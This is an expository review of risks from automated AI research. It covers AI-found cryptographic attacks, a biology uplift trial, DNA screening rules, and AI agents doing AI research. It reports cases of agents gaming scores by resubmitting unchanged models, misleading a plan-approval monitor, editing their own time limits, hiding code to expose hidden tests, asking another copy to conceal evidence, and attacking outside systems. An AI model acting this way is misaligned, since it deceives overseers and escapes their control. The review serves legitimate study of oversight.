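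People did very little of the research. The person who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. For AES, a researcher built the software the agents worked in and then sent a few short messages.

Those messages made a potentially dangerous result more likely, though. The agents at first concluded that there was nothing to find in such a heavily studied cipher, and later tried to switch to an easier one. The researcher told them to keep the target and look for something worth publishing. This encouragement required no knowledge of cryptography, and a user could put it in an agent's standing instructions.

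Each result cost about $100,000 in model fees. Most individuals could not afford that, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could. If the cost of repeating such a search halved every year, it would be about $3,000 after five years.

The AES attack took much longer to check than the HAWK attack. The team could run the whole HAWK attack, so they could test it directly. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in an idea that the model had developed in a week. The model also found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The researchers could check this attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovered the key. People can usually test an attack that they could use in practice, so the slow checking that protects readers from false claims gives little protection from practical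 attacks.

### Who heard about the attacks

Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the attack in June, more than a month before publication, and notified readers of NIST's public mailing list when it released the results. It asked academics whether the findings were valid, and sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It has not yet published full details of the attack on LEA or of several other attacks. This is Anthropic's own account, but HAWK's designers and the mailing list's readers could contradict it if it were wrong.

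If nobody had been watching, the outcome would have depended on what the operator had set the system to do. A system that posted its papers automatically would have given HAWK's designers no warning. That would have mattered little because nobody has deployed HAWK, but for a scheme in use, automatic posting would put working attack code online before anyone had a replacement. A malicious operator would keep the result secret. If nobody read the system's reports, the weakness would remain, and anyone else with the same model and budget might find it again.

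A cryptographic weakness can be harder to repair than a software bug. A company can often fix a bug with an update, but replacing an algorithm means agreeing on a new one and installing it everywhere. Standardising quantum-resistant algorithms has already taken nearly a decade. Anthropic asks how researchers should react if a model breaks a system that people depend on, and thinks academia, government and industry will have to answer this together. Any procedure they agree on will work only if someone knows that the result exists.

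The attacks were also useful. NIST holds its competitions so that people find weaknesses before anyone relies on a design, and Anthropic has begun to audit other schemes. A ban on this kind of research would leave the weaknesses for someone else to find.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

A biological design is much further from causing harm than a working attack on a cipher, because someone has to make it and test whether it works as predicted. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with this laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Working with a harmless virus, the participants had eight weeks in a laboratory to complete five tasks that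 together resemble making a virus from a known sequence.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Some secondary results favoured AI. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group) and finished about six days earlier. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. The AI models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

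The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit on its main measure, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as they would in a real project, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them. However, the models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous answers, so blocked answers did not lower the estimate of AI's help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, since models and users have both improved since mid-2025.

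For unsupervised systems, the trial's more important limitation is that it tested AI as an assistant to people, who chose what to ask, judged the answers and did everything by hand. The result is good evidence that practical skill was still a barrier for novices in 2025. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, or about an agent that designs experiments for laboratory robots to carry out.

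AI helps much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents tasks that combine biology and software, the leading models match or exceed human experts. Its scores exclude tasks that a model refused, so they don't measure how often a user would get an answer. The trial's reassuring result is less relevant to an unsupervised research system, because such a system works mostly on a computer.

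### Developers' tests and thresholds

AI developers run their own tests before releasing a model. Their safety frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a threshold may concern helping novices make a known weapon or helping experts create a new one. The second kind is the most relevant to an unsupervised system that does original research, but experts are much harder to recruit for tests than novices.

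The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent test by Reflection, an AI company that was preparing to release a model called Beam. Novices used either an early version of Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a known virus. Reflection chose a known threat so that the test would not require new biological research. Experts graded the plans against 14 requirements for a workable plan. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so even a high grade would not show that a novice could carry one out. Reflection is only beginning laboratory trials for more capable models.

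The test measures marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond that of what is already available. It is reasonable for one company to measure this, but doing so can hide a gradual increase. If each of ten successive models gave 10 percent more help than the one before, each release would look minor, but the tenth would give about 2.6 times as much help as the model before the first.

Companies still make most of these judgements themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no US federal law gives the government broad powers to regulate AI in the biological sciences. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In June Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a public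 agency.

### Screening DNA orders

Turning a biological design into something physical usually requires synthetic DNA or RNA. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Screening works the same way whether a person or an AI system designed the sequence, so it does not depend on anyone having supervised the research.

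Screening orders for dangerous sequences has two weaknesses. NIST has warned that AI might design dangerous sequences that current screening tools cannot recognise, and a customer rejected by one supplier can try another. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) also sets out the aim of keeping it uncertain which suppliers might let an order through.

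Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and 90 percent of those would catch a particular order. A supplier chosen at random would reject it 72 percent of the time, but a buyer who tries three has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.72³) that at least one will fill it. Screening is therefore much more effective if suppliers also report rejected orders to the authorities.

The United States has moved towards such a system. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces government guidance back to 2010, when it was voluntary. Later rules tied screening to federal funding, but a 2025 executive order set them aside. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of several leading AI companies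 supported it.

According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a White House policy issued on 5 November will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, use screening software that NIST has verified, and report suspicious orders. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must run only jobs that verified software has authorised. Violators can lose their funding for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

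The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a person planning harm is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers and to combine two pending bills. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes the Senate bill, which would cover every company that sells to US customers and test their screening with simulated attacks.

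A US law would still leave gaps abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that suppliers elsewhere may adopt US rules to keep American customers.

### Rules for research done on a computer

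A separate US policy from July 2026 restricts federal support for certain dangerous biological research. It replaces rules built around a short list of pathogens with an assessment of what the research could lead to (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). This approach suits research by AI systems, which may propose something that isn't on any list.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that came from computer-based work. It does not prohibit the computer-based work itself unless a country or organisation of concern is involved, so an unsupervised system could complete a hazardous design before the restrictions applied. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor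 such research.

### Remote laboratories and access to models

Remote (or "cloud") laboratories run experiments for customers who may never visit. Novices in Hong and colleagues' trial struggled with practical work, some of which a remote laboratory could do for them. Its staff could also notice a dangerous experiment if they checked who the customer was and what the experiment was for. The November policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and on customers with federal funding, but neither NTI nor the Congressional Research Service describes a general duty for remote laboratories to check their own customers. A laboratory that accepts orders from software would also need to know which person or institution is responsible for the agent placing them.

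Developers can also limit who uses their models or block hazardous requests. These limits are mostly voluntary, and determined users can get around some of them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards, including regional access restrictions, but it did not claim that they intended harm. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a general way past ChatGPT's biological safeguards, which lets it fix weaknesses before others exploit them. But a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, and those people can run it without the developer's filters or logs.

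Limits on access to AI models matter most in cryptography, where an attacker needs no supplier or laboratory. But withholding the strongest models from everyone would also withhold them from the people who maintain ciphers, who need these models to look for weaknesses. A developer could give vetted researchers earlier access and keep records of what they find. It would then have to decide whom to trust, and outsiders would have little way to judge its choices unless it published them.

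## AI systems that do research on AI

Research on AI happens mostly on a computer, so an agent can try hundreds of ideas in a few days. Success is usually measured by a score, such as the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, and the agent often has some influence over how that score is produced.

The results of AI research can go straight into the next AI system. A false claim about a drug has to get through trials before it reaches patients, but an AI company could adopt a new training method within days, and the model trained with it might do the next round of research. Mistakes matter most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, because later systems may rely on a safeguard that doesn't work.

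### Raising a score without doing the research

Suppose a company wants a language model that admits when it doesn't know something. Nobody can check every conversation, so a researcher chooses a test and tells an agent to raise the model's score on it. The agent could then do the following:

1. It trains the model with a new method and submits it for testing. The model scores 60 percent.
2. It submits the same model again and gets 62 percent, because the model's answers vary a little from run to run.
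3. A better method might take hours to develop and then fail, while another submission takes minutes. The agent submits the unchanged model eight more times.
4. It reports the best of the ten scores, 65 percent.

If a model's scores vary with a standard deviation of three points, the best of ten will be almost five points too high on average. The agent has reported a real score and followed its instructions, but the model is no more candid than before. A supervisor who knew why the company wanted the test would not count this as an improvement, but an automatic leaderboard would, unless it averaged repeated scores or allowed only one score per model.

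AI agents at Anthropic have tried to improve AI models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, searched the records of 1,601 such attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent used training data that imitated the test, and in eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved the agents' plans. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

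Only one of the 39 cases of cheating reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it did so through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. But the count includes only cheating that an AI monitor flagged and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may have overlooked the same problems they did. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

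An agent can also change the conditions of its work. In some runs, Sakana's 2024 AI Scientist could not complete its experiment within the time limit, so it extended the limit by editing the code. An agent can do this without any wish to escape control, but the operator still pays for computing time that nobody approved. Enforcing the limit with separate software that the agent cannot change would prevent this.

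Agents can also do harm outside the experiment. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked an outside company's systems, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### When cheating distorts a measurement of ability

Score-seeking also makes it harder to measure how capable an AI system is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a measure called the 50 percent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

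In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

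| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments measures the model's ability fairly. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model could not fully automate AI research.

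METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. A later model that seemed to cheat less would be harder to interpret, because it might have become more honest or training might have taught it to cheat without being noticed. There is some evidence for the second possibility, since OpenAI had told METR of incidents that included attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence.

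### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The cheating that Chen and colleagues recorded was a small part of an experiment that mostly went well. In August 2026 they reported that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had found ways to reduce ten failures in small, publicly available language models:

- Honesty: deception, unsupported claims (hallucination), concealed uncertainty, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.
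- Resistance to manipulation: obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safety training (jailbreaks), and following instructions hidden in documents or other data (prompt injection).
- Conduct towards people and goals: social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and submitted it for scoring. The agents shared their results on a forum and could build on one another's code.

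The scoring made it difficult to succeed by improving results on only one test. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If the original model scored 40 percent and the trained one 70 percent, the method had closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests. A method that closed 50 percent of the gap on one test and 8 percent on another would get √(0.50 × 0.08), or 20 percent, compared with 29 percent under an ordinary average. A method that closed none of the gap on even one test would get zero overall.

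The agents never saw the test questions. Before training began, each agent had to write a description of its method, which it could not change after the results came in, and an AI monitor compared this description with the code. Chen and colleagues also kept a further test for each failure hidden from the agents, and the top method from the leaderboard beat the original model on all ten of these tests. The methods they selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, a program that stages conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour.

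Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. A full run of five agents would cost about $960 in model fees at the stated $4 per agent-hour, less than the $1,200 due to one person for eight hours.

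Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it. Researchers at a leading laboratory, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas. The experiment supports the claim that agents can supply many promising methods more strongly than the claim that they are better researchers than humans.

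In another test, 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which agents chose their own direction had similar results. The human idea had less to add here than human advice did in Liu and colleagues' research system, because people had already chosen the failures and built the tests, and every agent began by surveying the existing literature. Agents that worked on two unpublished NeurIPS questions, where success was not measured by a score, did much worse.

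The most direct example of one AI system's research being used to train another is an early trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an unfinished version of Anthropic's slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had used this audit to choose the data, which probably made the result look better than it was. The audit also covered only the ten failures.

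### Safety results that are hard to score

Many questions in alignment research have no reliable measure of progress. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automation will therefore speed up work on AI capabilities much more than work on safety. A program either passes or fails a coding test, but it is hard to define what it means for an AI system to accept correction, or how it should act when two people give it conflicting orders. Without a reliable measure, people have to judge the research themselves, and flawed research that convinces them can be put to use.

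An agent might design a detector for deceptive answers that catches 99 percent of the available examples. If those examples all came from models that had been told to lie, the detector may have learned to recognise the effects of that instruction rather than deception itself. A company that adopted the detector could miss a later model that deceived users for some other reason. The company's researchers might take the lack of alarms as evidence that their training had prevented deception, and use the same training on the next model.

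The main reply to this worry is that researchers can test many safety methods on cases that were not used to develop them. In the example, they could try the detector on models that had learned to deceive in a different way. Chen and colleagues' experiment supports this reply. When the agents tried to improve results on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others, which shows why researchers need varied tests.

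This reply is convincing for failures that people already know how to provoke, but weaker for rare ones. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, yet a million users having one conversation each would encounter about 100 failures. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each test slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and think safety may improve more slowly than capability as a result.

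A hidden test is also much less useful if the model can tell that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, which openly mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of transcripts. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised the test in 29 percent. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that activity, misbehaviour increased modestly. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested, but this check works only if that awareness can be detected.

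### How much AI research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. An AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is level AL4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a person). Anthropic reported no work at AL5.

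The 26 percent therefore measures the work of directed agents, not unsupervised research. Anthropic derived it from internal records such as Slack messages and, according to its post on the index, used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate AI's contribution or miss help that people gave in conversation, and outsiders can't check the records. The rise from under 1 percent is too large to dismiss as a small rating error, but the exact figure is less certain. OpenAI's figures on how often its researchers intervene also rely on an AI classifier.

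When many agents run at once, people may review very little of their work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took place and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

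Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents working continuously would produce about a trillion tokens a day, some 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. The estimate assumes that the agents rarely wait for experiments to finish, and a supervisor can notice a bad plan without reading every word, but the gap between what the agents write and what people can read is too large for these two factors to close.

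The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, safety received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12 percent of the computing power for research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. The higher share for research carried out by AI is slight evidence against the idea that automation favours capability. But the figures cover only one week at one company, and safety research could receive more computing power and still progress more slowly than capability research.

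### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI speeds up AI research too much for the company's existing safeguards. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one way to meet it is if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

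In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, a finding that is now out of date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97.

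METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November, after about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives AI's share as about 80 percent, an estimate METR considers highly uncertain.

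The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement in less well-defined work. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison. A faster pace can also come from a new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models.

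The public data alone are also ambiguous. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on thezvi's blog, argues that Anthropic's released models could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that its unreleased models do not. Outsiders cannot test those unreleased models. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster.

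Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than the benchmarks showed. Those using its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026), a survey of AI users, notes that such estimates can be too high because people take on tasks that AI does quickly but that they would otherwise have skipped. Even if the estimate is accurate, overall progress could be only about twice as fast, as it would be if AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

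METR found that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Assisted research therefore already carries the risk of faster AI progress. Removing the remaining supervisors could speed up progress further, since people would no longer delay the work, but supervisors are also best placed to notice when a higher score is not a real improvement.

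On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it expects, when it expects them, or how much they will speed up its research.

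The company's policy for this stage is to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The records would preserve evidence that a finished paper leaves out. The search would depend on a trustworthy AI overseer, and building one is one of the alignment problems for which researchers do not yet have a reliable way to score results.
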